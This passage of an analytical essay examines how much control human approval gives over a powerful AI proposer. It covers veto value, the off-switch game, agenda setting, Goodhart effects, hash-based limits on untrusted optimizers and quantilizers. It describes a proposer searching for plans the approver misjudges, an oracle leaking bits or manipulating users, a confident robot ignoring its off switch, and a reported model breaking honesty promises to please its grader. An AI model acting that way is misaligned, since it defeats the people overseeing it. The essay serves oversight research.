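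The theorem applies only to deviations that the system can't detect without the approver. If the control system can read a river gauge, it needs no votes to keep the water below a certain level. But it can't learn from a gauge how the council weighs farmland against houses. The theorem also doesn't limit the approver's ability to stop the system. If the town can safely switch the control system off and leave the sluices as they are, one timely "no" vote ends the drift, however fast it was. Switching the system off doesn't help if the river would then flood the town.

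### Ten bits per second

Even if reading and thinking took no time, the rate at which a person could answer would be limited by how fast human behaviour can convey information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates this rate at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. A skilled typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit. The paper's figures for other activities, from video games to memory contests, mostly fall between about 5 and 50 bits per second.

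Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that such estimates leave out most of what the brain does to control the body. Keeping one's balance or handling an object takes constant fine adjustments that a count of keystrokes misses. The result also depends on which differences between actions the researcher counts. Both objections matter for neuroscience, but much less for approval, which relies on the kind of deliberate choice Zheng and Meister measured.

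At 10 bits per second, a person could express 33 bits in 3.3 seconds and all 166,096 bits of the fifteen-page flood scheme in under five hours. During one ten-hour review, they could express 360,000 bits, but a vote conveys at most one. People can therefore express themselves much faster than binary approval allows. The process is slow because they spend most of the time working out what to say, and the yes-or-no format then discards nearly all of it.

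The rate becomes a constraint when an AI system acts quickly. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second could receive at most about 0.01 bits per decision from one person, even if that person did nothing else and never needed to think. Stepwise approval is possible only if most of those decisions need no approval, so somebody has to define which ones are consequential. Suppose 1,000 a day are, and each takes an hour of the explanation and questions Schulman describes. The system would then need 125 people working eight-hour shifts. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman expects AI-run companies to operate much faster than human-run ones, and concedes that there would be a lot of pressure to abandon the requirement because it slows things down.

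## How much one bit can change and how much it is worth

When people have time to give only a few answers, what each answer can do matters more. A one-bit vote can't describe a flood-protection plan, but it may save a town from a disastrous one. In control theory, the amount of information a controller has limits how much order it can create, but the value of that information depends on the stakes and can be enormous.

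### What feedback adds to control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that act blindly. They measured success by how much a controller reduces the system's entropy, because a system under control should end up in one of a few states wherever it started. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the action. Then

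H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

where B is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve, from whatever starting distribution suits it best. Each bit the controller learns about the system can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an evenly balanced bit leaves it evenly balanced. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. Measuring one bit has let it remove one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends at 1 in a tenth of cases. The uncertainty then falls by 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits, which is also the information the sensor provides.

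A short proof appears in a longer paper from 2004 by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Take all the cases in which the controller chooses some action c. Within those cases the action never varies, so the controller does no better than a blind one that always chooses c and starts from the same mix of states. Hence H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B. Averaging over all actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Since H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C),

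H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B = I(X;C) + B

When the town council is the controller, C is a yes or a no, so I(X;C) is at most 1 bit. Suppose the proposer's scheme is equally likely to be any of 1,024, and a refusal replaces it with its mirror image on the opposite bank, which is also one of the 1,024. Always approving or always refusing would leave the entropy at 10 bits, so B is zero and the council can remove at most one of those bits. For example, it could refuse every scheme that puts the dam on the east bank, which would leave the 512 schemes on the west bank.

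Under an ordinary veto, the theorem's limit on entropy reduction is much higher, because a council can make the outcome certain by refusing everything. This removes all 10 bits without the council reading anything, so B is 10 and the limit is 11 bits, which is more than there are to remove. Low entropy is a poor measure of a council's success, since a perfectly predictable outcome can still be bad, such as a town flooding every spring.

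*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, warns that the inequality is false if B is defined so that the blind controller has to start from the same distribution as the sighted one. In its example, the state and the action are both strings of five binary digits. An action that matches the state turns it into 00000, while any other action produces one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is one of two strings, equally likely. The sighted controller can tell them apart, so it always matches the state and leaves no uncertainty. The best blind controller matches half the time and leaves 3.5 bits of uncertainty, so one bit of information makes a difference of 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B allows the blind controller to start from a string it already knows.

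The theorem covers only one action. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the multi-step version "very weak". That version adds up the information gained at each step but leaves out what earlier observations contribute to later actions, and it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. It is therefore much less useful for repeated approval than counting the possible endings.

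Bania gets a more useful result by bounding loss instead of entropy. In a simple example, a controller takes a noisy reading of a normally distributed error and tries to cancel it. If the correction shares I bits of information with the original error, the remaining mean squared error is at least 1/4^I of what it was, so one bit can remove at most three-quarters of it. If a council says only whether a sluice is too high or too low, and the proposer then lowers or raises it by the best fixed amount, the correction removes 64% of the mean squared error, which is fairly close to the limit.

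### A password worth a million bits

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits allows a system to perform at most N more bits of optimization. In his setup, the system receives a random goal, observes something about the world and acts. He measured optimization by the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, not by entropy. This measure is the same as influence, with the system's goal in place of the approver's wishes.

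Wentworth soon found a counterexample, helped by suggestions from a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. In it, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who guesses the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A sender who has seen the password can convey the full million bits, so observing 50 bits adds a million bits of optimization.

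Observing a single bit can roughly double a channel's capacity. Suppose half of all possible messages will get through, and one bit tells the sender which half. Without that bit, about half the messages are lost. Wentworth guessed that doubling was about the most one bit could do for a system that could already achieve something, though another commenter saw no reason to expect any limit. The password example is consistent with Wentworth's guess, because a billionth of a bit doubled fifty times is about a million bits.

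Some readers thought the example was artificial because most of the world doesn't respond to short codes. One answer was that it takes few bits to specify the catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and that knowing it lets people make large amounts of food and explosives. The reply was that this is knowledge of nature's laws, which have short descriptions because they are the same everywhere, and that people had to run many experiments to learn it.

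The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their theorem limits how predictable a controller can make the outcome. Without the password, the output is almost certainly zero, so learning the password can't reduce the entropy much further. Wentworth instead measures how much the outcome reveals about the goal. Learning the password increases this, because each goal then leads to its own message instead of nearly all of them leading to zero.

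The counterexample doesn't help a council that can only approve or refuse, either. The sender who knows the password can choose among an astronomical number of messages, but the council has only two possible actions, however much it reads about the river. Suppose the council knows the code to the control room for the town's flood defences, and can only choose whether to let the proposer in. If it does, the proposer types the million bits of commands. The council's wishes determine whether those commands reach the sluices, but not what the commands are.

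The one-bit bound on a single answer does need a small repair to cover this case, because the facts the council observes can affect both its vote and the outcome. Let F be those facts and, as before, let W be the council's wishes, A its answer and O the outcome. If the facts are independent of the wishes, then

I(W;O) ≤ I(W;O,F) = I(W;O|F) ≤ I(W;A|F) ≤ H(A|F) ≤ 1 bit

The first inequality holds because the outcome and F together reveal at least as much about W as the outcome alone. The equality holds because F alone reveals nothing about W. Once the facts are fixed, the remaining steps are the same as in the original proof. The council's influence is therefore at most 1 bit, however many facts it learns.

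In a later discussion of Wentworth's question, one commenter reached the same figure, 1 bit, for a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Pressing it may put the building into a very specific state, but only because somebody has already connected the doors. The commenter argued that most of the optimization went into creating the button. For example, ten doors can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations. The wiring rules out all but two, which is 9 bits of selection, and the button supplies the tenth. Similarly, the proposer of a flood scheme has reduced a vast number of possible futures to two, the scheme and the untouched river, and the council picks one.

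### What a veto is worth

Picking one of two futures can matter more than anything else the council does, because one of them may be a disaster. Let U be the value of the proposed scheme to the town, with the fallback worth 0. A council that never makes mistakes accepts the scheme whenever U is positive, so it gets U or 0, whichever is larger. Without a vote on each scheme, the town would have to accept all of them or none, and the better of those two policies is worth the larger of E[U] and 0. The value of the veto is therefore

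E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

If U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, accepting everything and refusing everything are both worth 0 on average. The veto is then worth

E[max(U,0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

When the average scheme is better than the fallback, a perfect council refuses fewer schemes and the veto is worth less.

| Average value of a scheme | Schemes that deserve a no | Bits per answer | Value of a perfect veto | Error rate that cancels the value |
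|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.40σ | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 0.89 | 0.20σ | 22% |
| 1σ | 16% | 0.63 | 0.083σ | 7% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.16 | 0.0085σ | 0.4% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.015 | 0.0004σ | 0.01% |

The value falls much faster than the number of bits because, in a normal distribution with a high average, the few schemes worse than the fallback are usually only slightly worse.

Disasters don't have to follow that pattern. Suppose 999 schemes in 1,000 improve the town by 1 point and the other one destroys it. Each of the council's answers carries 0.011 bits on average. If destruction subtracts 100 points, accepting everything is worth 0.9 points per scheme and a perfect veto adds 0.1. If destruction subtracts 10,000 points, accepting everything loses 9 points per scheme, so a town without a veto should refuse them all. The veto is then worth 1 point per scheme, ten times as much as before,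 although the number of bits hasn't changed. If the proposer would otherwise build every scheme, the veto adds 10 points per scheme. A vote on whether to paint a bridge red or blue can carry a whole bit but be worth almost nothing.

Mistakes also affect value and information differently. If schemes average 0 and the council errs 10% of the time, each answer conveys 0.53 bits instead of 1, but the veto keeps 80% of its value. The same error rate does far more harm when most schemes are good. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which a veto does no better than accepting everything, assuming the council is equally likely to misjudge every scheme. This break-even rate is the value of a perfect veto divided by the average absolute value of U. When the average scheme is worth 1σ, a council that errs more than 7% of the time would do better to accept everything, because it loses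 more by rejecting good schemes than it saves by rejecting bad ones.

The same formula appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which is about whether a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper, a robot's only objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

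If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U],0). The robot's incentive to leave its off switch working is therefore exactly the value of the veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

Δ = min{E[max(U,0)], E[max(−U,0)]}

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting without permission. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The paper compares this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational decision.

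The robot's incentive to keep the veto disappears as it becomes certain of U. A robot that is certain, and believes the human sometimes decides wrongly, does better by ignoring the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too sure of what people want and knows them to be irrational. Because the incentive depends on the robot's own beliefs about U, a robot that is confident and wrong may see almost no reason to keep a veto that is worth a great deal to the human.

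Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to them and β measures how unreliable their judgment is. An action that would leave them worse off by β gets through 27% of the time, but one that would leave them worse off by 5β gets through less than 1% of the time. With errors like these, a veto keeps its value at higher error rates than the table shows. This error model seems reasonable for choices people understand. But if a council can't follow a flood scheme, there is no reason to expect its biggest mistakes to be the rarest, so the table is probably a better guide there.

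### The square-root law

If the schemes average 0, a veto is worth 0.40σ. The average scheme in the better half is worth 0.80σ, but the council gets only half of that because it refuses half the schemes, and each refusal leaves the river as it was. To get a scheme from the better half every time, the council would have to hear two proposals on average, which would give it one bit of selection.

How much can more bits of selection add? Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a limit for plan values that are *sub-Gaussian*. Roughly, this means that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If selection changes the base distribution Q into P, the expected value rises by at most σ√(2D), where D is the divergence of P from Q in nats. Since b bits are b ln 2 nats, this is

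gain ≤ σ√(2b ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ√b

The proof relies on a standard inequality by Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any positive number λ:

λ·E_P[U] ≤ D + ln E_Q[e^(λU)]

By definition, sub-Gaussian values satisfy ln E_Q[e^(λU)] ≤ λ·E_Q[U] + λ²σ²/2. Substituting this and dividing by λ gives

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).

One bit of selection can therefore improve the average plan by at most 1.18σ, and 33 bits by at most 6.8σ. The thirty-third bit raises the limit by only about 0.10σ. Even 1,000 bits, the bottom of Steinhardt's range, would allow no more than 37σ. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit. Exceeding it requires a different base distribution, such as one that produces outstanding plans more often.

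*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) considers an analyst who reports the most interesting-looking of many noisy results. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the reported result overstates the truth by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the results. The same inequality limits how much a council can gain by choosing from a menu. A choice among 16 schemes carries at most 4 bits, so it can raise the expected value by at most 2.35σ. The distribution of the best of 16 random schemes diverges from that of a single random scheme by only 2.65 bits, which lowers the limit to 1.92σ. If values are normally distributed, the expected gain is 1.77σ.

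These limits are all in units of σ, which grows with the stakes. Suppose half of the proposer's plans would destroy the town and the other half would spare it. One bit of selection raises the chance of survival from 50% to 100%. If survival counts as 1 and destruction as 0, σ is 1/2 and the square-root law allows a gain of at most 0.59. The actual gain of 0.5 is close to that limit.

### Heavy tails and flawed yardsticks

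The square-root law can fail badly when extreme values are more common. The table compares a normal distribution with an exponential one, whose tail is somewhat heavier, and with a power law in which doubling a value makes it eight times as rare. Each figure is the average of the selected plans minus the average of all plans, in standard deviations.

| Selection | Square-root limit | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
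|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 4 bits | 2.35 | 1.97 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| 10 bits | 3.72 | 3.37 | 6.93 | 15.7 |
| 33 bits | 6.76 | 6.49 | 22.9 | about 3,500 |

With the exponential distribution, each bit adds 0.69σ to the average value of the selected plans. With the power law, each bit multiplies that average by 1.26, so later bits add far more than early ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an arbitrarily large average. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average can grow this much because making extreme values less rare raises it a lot, even if the rest of the distribution barely changes. Suppose plans follow the power law from the table, with a minimum value of 1 and an average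 of 1.5. Values above a million turn up once in 10¹⁸ plans. A proposer that produced them once in 10,000 plans would raise the average to about 150, with a divergence of only 0.0045 bits.

A proposer or a council usually has to select plans by a score, such as the council's rating, that equals the true value plus some error. If the high scores come from the error, the score can rise without limit while the plans get no better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

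Suppose first that value and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. High scores then come from value and error in equal parts. Plans in the top one in 2³³ by score are 4.6σ better than average, compared with 6.5σ if the score had no error. Stricter selection still yields better plans despite the error.

When the error follows the same power law as before, with a standard deviation close to that of the true value, choosing from the top sixteenth by score (4 bits of selection) improves the true value by about 1.3σ. Choosing from the top 1,024th (10 bits) improves it by only 0.30σ, and 33 bits improve it by 0.0015σ. As the bar rises, more of the plans above it have high scores because of a huge error, which is much more common than an equally huge true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that the gain approaches zero as selection gets stricter if the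 error has a heavy enough tail, the true value has a sufficiently lighter one and the two are independent. They also showed that stricter selection raises the true value without limit if the error's tail is extremely light and the true value has no upper limit.

So a council whose ratings contain occasional huge errors would do better to accept any scheme in the top sixteenth than to insist on the highest-rated scheme in ten billion. Mroueh reaches a related conclusion for scores that exaggerate more as selection moves further from the base distribution. In that case Mroueh subtracts a penalty from the limit on real improvement, and uses it to explain experiments in which heavy optimization of a score made a language model's real performance worse. But if no rating is wrong by more than some fixed amount, the top-rated scheme on a menu can be worse than the best one by at most twice that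 amount.

Kwa and colleagues gathered some evidence about how such errors behave in practice by examining two *reward models*, programs trained to score a language model's answers as people would. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and the tests gave no clear evidence of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring one for 1% of answers would have taken about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

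That is mildly reassuring about reward models of that size, but less so about a council judging a superintelligence's plans. Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors aren't independent of true value, and they warn that future scores may have heavier tails. Random sampling is also a weak test for errors that occur once in ten billion plans, but a superintelligent proposer could find such errors by searching. A plan might earn a superb rating because its summary is persuasive, or because its worst effects appear only after fifty years, and the council couldn't tell it from one that deserved the rating.

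## When the proposer has aims of its own

Whether a superintelligent proposer would search for the approver's mistakes depends on its aims. So far, the proposer has mostly drawn plans at random or tried to help. If it instead has aims of its own and can predict the approver's answers, it will search the acceptance set for the plan that best serves those aims and propose it. The approver will prefer that plan to the fallback, but perhaps only slightly.

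### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this situation for local referendums on public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters either accept it or keep the status quo. The setter knows the voters' preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. The motive needn't be selfish, since a superintendent may believe that schools deserve more money.

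Suppose the town council would ideally spend 10 million dollars on flood defences and prefers budgets closer to that figure. If it refuses the proposal, last year's budget of 6 million continues, so it will accept anything between 6 and 14 million. A proposer that wants the largest possible budget, and must propose a multiple of 0.1 million, asks for 13.9 million. The council accepts because 13.9 million is 3.9 million from its ideal, while the fallback is 4 million away. Although the council was free to refuse, theaccepted budget is only 0.1 million closer to its ideal than the fallback, a fortieth of the improvement the ideal budget would have given it.

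A worse fallback makes the result worse too.

| Budget if the council refuses | Budget the proposer asks for | Distance from the council's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 10.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 6 million | 13.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 3 million | 16.9 million | 6.9 million |
| 0 | 19.9 million | 9.9 million |

Romer and Rosenthal prove the general version for majority votes. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never lowers the budget that voters approve, and usually raises it. People can therefore gain by giving up part of their veto. If the council lets the proposer spend 9 million without asking, it ends up with a budget of 10.9 million, compared with 19.9 million if it insists on approving every dollar.

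Romer and Rosenthal's main example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and would have to demolish it first. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a budget that every one of them would like to cut. They raised the same concern about "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal then before the US Congress to review federal programmes every five years as if they had no budget. Its supporters hoped to eliminate waste, but few members of Congress would let an important programme's funding drop to zero, so the agency running it could ask for more.

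They also suggested testing the model on school districts in Oregon, which could raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on a district's tax base in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Districts with a small base in 1916 had to ask voters for nearly everything, so the model predicts that they would later spend more than otherwise similar districts.

The approver is in the weakest position when they most need a plan. A town that expects to flood this spring will accept a flood-defence scheme with many features it dislikes. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes what happens if a proposal is rejected, but a superintelligence may have changed that outcome through its earlier approved plans. If the town has replaced its old embankments with sluices that only the superintelligence can operate, refusing the next upgrade could leave the town without defences.

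A smaller difference in aims does less damage. If the proposer's ideal is 12 million and the fallback is 6 million, it asks for 12 million, because it has no reason to go higher. If the fallback is 9 million, it still has to settle for 10.9 million.

### Menus, rounds and rivals

A longer menu doesn't help the council if the same proposer fills it. The proposer can list 13.9 million alongside fifteen larger sums that the council likes less than the fallback. Extra rounds don't help either if the proposer knows how many there will be. The council will accept 13.9 million in the last round, so the proposer can wait until then. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the analysis to setters that exploit a sequence of elections.

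Competition between two proposers helps if each gains only when the council chooses its own scheme. One can then undercut a bid of 13.9 million with 13.8 million, and they will keep undercutting each other until they reach 10 million. But if both want the town to spend as much as possible, neither has a reason to undercut the other. Two copies of the same AI system might well be in that position.

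All these examples assume that the council understands the proposal perfectly. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who are unsure what the agenda setter wants and know more about the status quo than about the proposal. A council facing a superintelligence is closer to that position. Voters in the model may be able to rely on credible endorsements and on the fact that getting a proposal onto the ballot costs something. A council could similarly ask an adviser it trusts, but the adviser would need to be able to judge the proposal.

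### Control without a refusal

The council in these examples approves every proposal, and anyone who knew how the proposer worked could predict this, so the council's answers carry no information. Yet its wishes have a large effect on the budget. Suppose its ideal is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from 10 to 25, and the fallback is 6 million. The proposer asks for 13.9 million if the ideal is 10, 15.9 million if it is 11, and so on up to 43.9 million. Each of the 16 ideals leads to a different budget, so the council has 4 bits of influence.

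This doesn't violate the one-bit bound, which assumes that the proposer doesn't know what the approver wants. Here the council's wishes affect the outcome through the proposer's predictions. The example also shows that a large influence can bring little benefit. The council has four times as much influence as any single vote could give it, but the outcome is only 0.1 million closer to its ideal than if it had refused.

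An approver can have substantial control despite the one-bit bound, because its standard covers every possible plan, including those that nobody ever proposes. A proposer that can predict how the approver will apply the standard has to meet it from the start.

The cost to the proposer is easy to count. If there are N plans and the standard passes one in 2^k, the number of plans it can get through falls from N to N/2^k, and its freedom of choice falls from log₂ N bits to

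log₂(N/2^k) = log₂ N − k bits

Suppose the proposer ranks all the plans by its own aims, and this ranking is unrelated to the standard. Without an approver, it would carry out its favourite. If one plan in 1,024 meets the standard, it has to go about 1,024 places down its list, on average, to find one that passes. A proposer whose favourite already meets the standard gives up nothing, so k bits is the most it has to give up in this sense.

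Influence doesn't measure this kind of control when all approvers share the same standard. In the earlier bridge example, the approver had no influence, but if the proposer discarded the unsound designs only because any approver would have refused them, the standard reduced its freedom by 10 bits. An approval rate near 100% is similarly ambiguous, because people may accept anything or the proposer may never bring them anything they would refuse.

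A strict standard is worth more if the approver can commit to it. A council that could bind itself to refuse any budget above 10.5 million would get a proposal for 10.5 million, since the proposer prefers that to the fallback of 6 million. Without a binding rule, the council will be tempted to give in when the proposer asks for 13.9 million, because refusing would leave it slightly worse off. Building codes partly solve this for towns, since an official can't waive them for an attractive project.

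Even a very strict standard of 33 bits, perfectly enforced, leaves the proposer to choose the remaining 166,063 bits of the fifteen-page flood scheme. A proposer with aims of its own can use all of them, so the council is safe only if it was right to think those bits don't matter.

### Plans the approver misjudges

A standard can exclude only what the approver can recognise. Suppose the council can judge only seven of the eleven features in its flood scheme, each of which takes 3 bits to set. The council may care about all 33 bits, but it can enforce at most 21. The proposer can set the other four features in any of 4,096 ways. If it chose at random, it would have a one in 4,096 chance of giving the council what it wants on all four, and it has no chance of doing so if its aims conflict with the council's on those features.

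Mistakes in the council's judgment are worse than gaps, because a search for the proposer's favourite plan tends to end at one the council misjudges. If the council judges every budget correctly, the proposer can get at most 13.9 million, so any plan that would give it more and still pass must be one the council misjudges. If such plans exist and the search is thorough enough to find them, they will rank above all the plans the council understands.

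A low error rate gives less protection when the proposer has aims of its own. If plans are random, the judge from earlier, who approves one harmful plan in a million, will rarely let one through. But a proposer that is looking for a harmful plan the judge would approve needs only one, and if it can search ten billion harmful plans, it will find about 10,000.

Testing the judge on a weaker proposer may not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes four ways selecting by an imperfect measure can go wrong. The adversarial one tends to appear last as optimization becomes more powerful. An adversary has reason to behave well until the tests are over, and one that arises from the system's own search won't exist until the search is strong enough to produce it.

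A proposer could also come to pursue approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what they believed their automated grader rewarded when this conflicted with what users or developers wanted. A late version broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

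### The regret button

Selection can go wrong in this way without a mind or hostile intention. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome somehow occurs.

The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The pump can't process English, so the user sets it to favour futures in which her body is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The user could ban explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each ban excludes only one kind of disaster, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the user values.

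The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which works as a veto. The pump makes futures in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. The user can't remember ever having pressed it. As they reach for it after the explosion, a burning beam falls and crushes them.

Suppose, for illustration, that among the futures that fulfil the wish, the user is content in 1%, presses the button in 90%, and is unable to press it in the remaining 9%. Removing the 90% amounts to 3.3 bits of selection. It raises the probability of a good result from 1% to 10%, and the probability that the user can't object from 9% to 90%. Both become ten times as likely because the user doesn't press the button in either case.

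Requiring an explicit yes avoids this failure, since a dead council can't approve a scheme. But the council usually answers before the scheme has had its effects, so it has to recognise in advance any future in which it could no longer object.

### Counting the answers left to an untrusted optimizer

If the danger comes from the proposer's freedom to choose among acceptable plans, one remedy is to reduce the number of acceptable plans. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, imagines an oracle that is very good at finding answers that pass a given test, but may choose among them to serve a hidden goal. Let S be the set of acceptable answers and D the dangerous ones among them. Fischer assumes that D is much smaller than S, since an answer has to be highly unusual to serve the hidden goal as well.

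The user adds a random requirement. A randomly chosen hash function assigns each possible answer one of m codes, and the user accepts only answers with the code 0. Each answer has a 1/m chance of qualifying, so

P(any dangerous answer qualifies) ≤ |D|/m

Average number of acceptable answers that qualify = |S|/m

P(no acceptable answer qualifies) ≤ m/|S|

where |D| and |S| are the numbers of answers in the two sets. The first line adds up the chances for each dangerous answer. The third follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average.

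Suppose there are a trillion acceptable answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and m is 100 million. The chance that any dangerous answer qualifies is at most one in 100,000, and about 10,000 acceptable answers remain. The oracle's freedom of choice falls from 40 bits to 13. This works without anyone having to recognise a dangerous answer, which is a great advantage over an ordinary veto.

Fischer admits that it is unclear how to choose m in practice. If m is too large, no answer will qualify, and the user will want to try again with a smaller m. But a deceptive oracle may have withheld its answer to get the user to lower m. One commenter noted that the oracle conveys one bit to the outside world each time it decides whether to answer, and wondered whether it could take over the world with a kilobyte. Fischer thought the danger could be worse than that if the oracle tricked people into asking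 many questions.

The longest dispute in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer* is about whether dangerous answers are rare. Gwern argued that an oracle needn't propose anything sinister to be dangerous. A plan to cure cancer might use a database with a weak default password, which lets outsiders copy the oracle. Most computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them, so this flaw could occur in a large share of acceptable plans. Fischer replied that ordinary security is much easier than defending against a superintelligent adversary, and that getting rid of the adversary would already be extremely useful.

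Gwern then asked what an oracle could do with a single bit. Suppose two databases are equally suitable, but one has a history of insecure defaults. An oracle that controls only this choice picks the insecure database every time, and nothing in the plan looks suspicious. Another commenter objected that this is an important bit rather than a random one. If the random requirement leaves two acceptable answers, the oracle can choose between those two plans, but it can't choose which detail to change. Fischer agreed and added that measuring optimization in bits is much subtler than it first appears.

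How much the distinction matters depends on how common the flaw is. If a share s of acceptable plans have the flaw and r randomly chosen plans remain, the oracle can find a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^r.

| Share of acceptable plans with the flaw | 1 plan left | 2 plans left | 10,000 plans left | No random requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | Almost 100% | 100% |
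| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.0000002% | 0.001% | 100% |

The random requirement is an excellent defence against a flaw that occurs once in a billion plans, and the objection to Gwern's example is right. But it achieves little against a flaw found in half of all plans, because even a random plan would have it half the time. Fischer accepts that the method suits only goals for which most acceptable answers are harmless. Another commenter doubted that most plans powerful enough to change humanity's situation are harmless, since most of them involve technology that could easily take over the world.

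### Random proposals and the 1/p bound

As m approaches the number of acceptable answers, only about one of them remains, so the oracle has almost no choice and the result is close to a random draw from the acceptable answers. *Embedded Agency* explains the appeal of such a draw with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one, even if they can't tell which one is bad.

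Random draws also allow a guarantee that doesn't depend on good judgment. Suppose plans come from a base distribution Q, and the council hears one after another until it accepts one. Let p be the share it would accept, and c(x) the harm from plan x, which is never negative. Each plan in the acceptance set S then goes ahead with probability Q(x)/p, so

expected harm = Σ (Q(x)/p)·c(x), over plans in S

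≤ (1/p)·Σ Q(x)·c(x), over all plans

The last sum is the average harm of a plan from the base distribution, so expected harm is at most 1/p times that average. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic and the council accepts one plan in 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the council approves every catastrophic plan it sees. A proposer that searched for a catastrophic plan the council would accept could raise the risk to 100%.

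Selection with b bits can multiply the harm by up to 2^b, while the square-root law limits the benefit to 1.18σ√b when values are sub-Gaussian. The limit on harm therefore grows much faster with b than the limit on benefit.

| Bits of selection | Largest possible gain in average value | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18σ | 2 times |
| 4 | 2.35σ | 16 times |
| 10 | 3.72σ | 1,024 times |
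| 33 | 6.76σ | 8.6 billion times |

The first few bits improve the plan more than later ones do, so an approver who worries about their own mistakes has good reason to accept a good plan rather than keep looking for a better one.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* build this restraint into the AI system. The institute that Karnofsky criticised, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises her proposal in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the best 10%, say. Its expected harm is then at most 10 times that of the base distribution, or 100 times if it picks from the best 1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guaranteed limit on harm serves the goal better on average. The calculation is the same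 as for the council, with the system's ranking in place of the council's vote.
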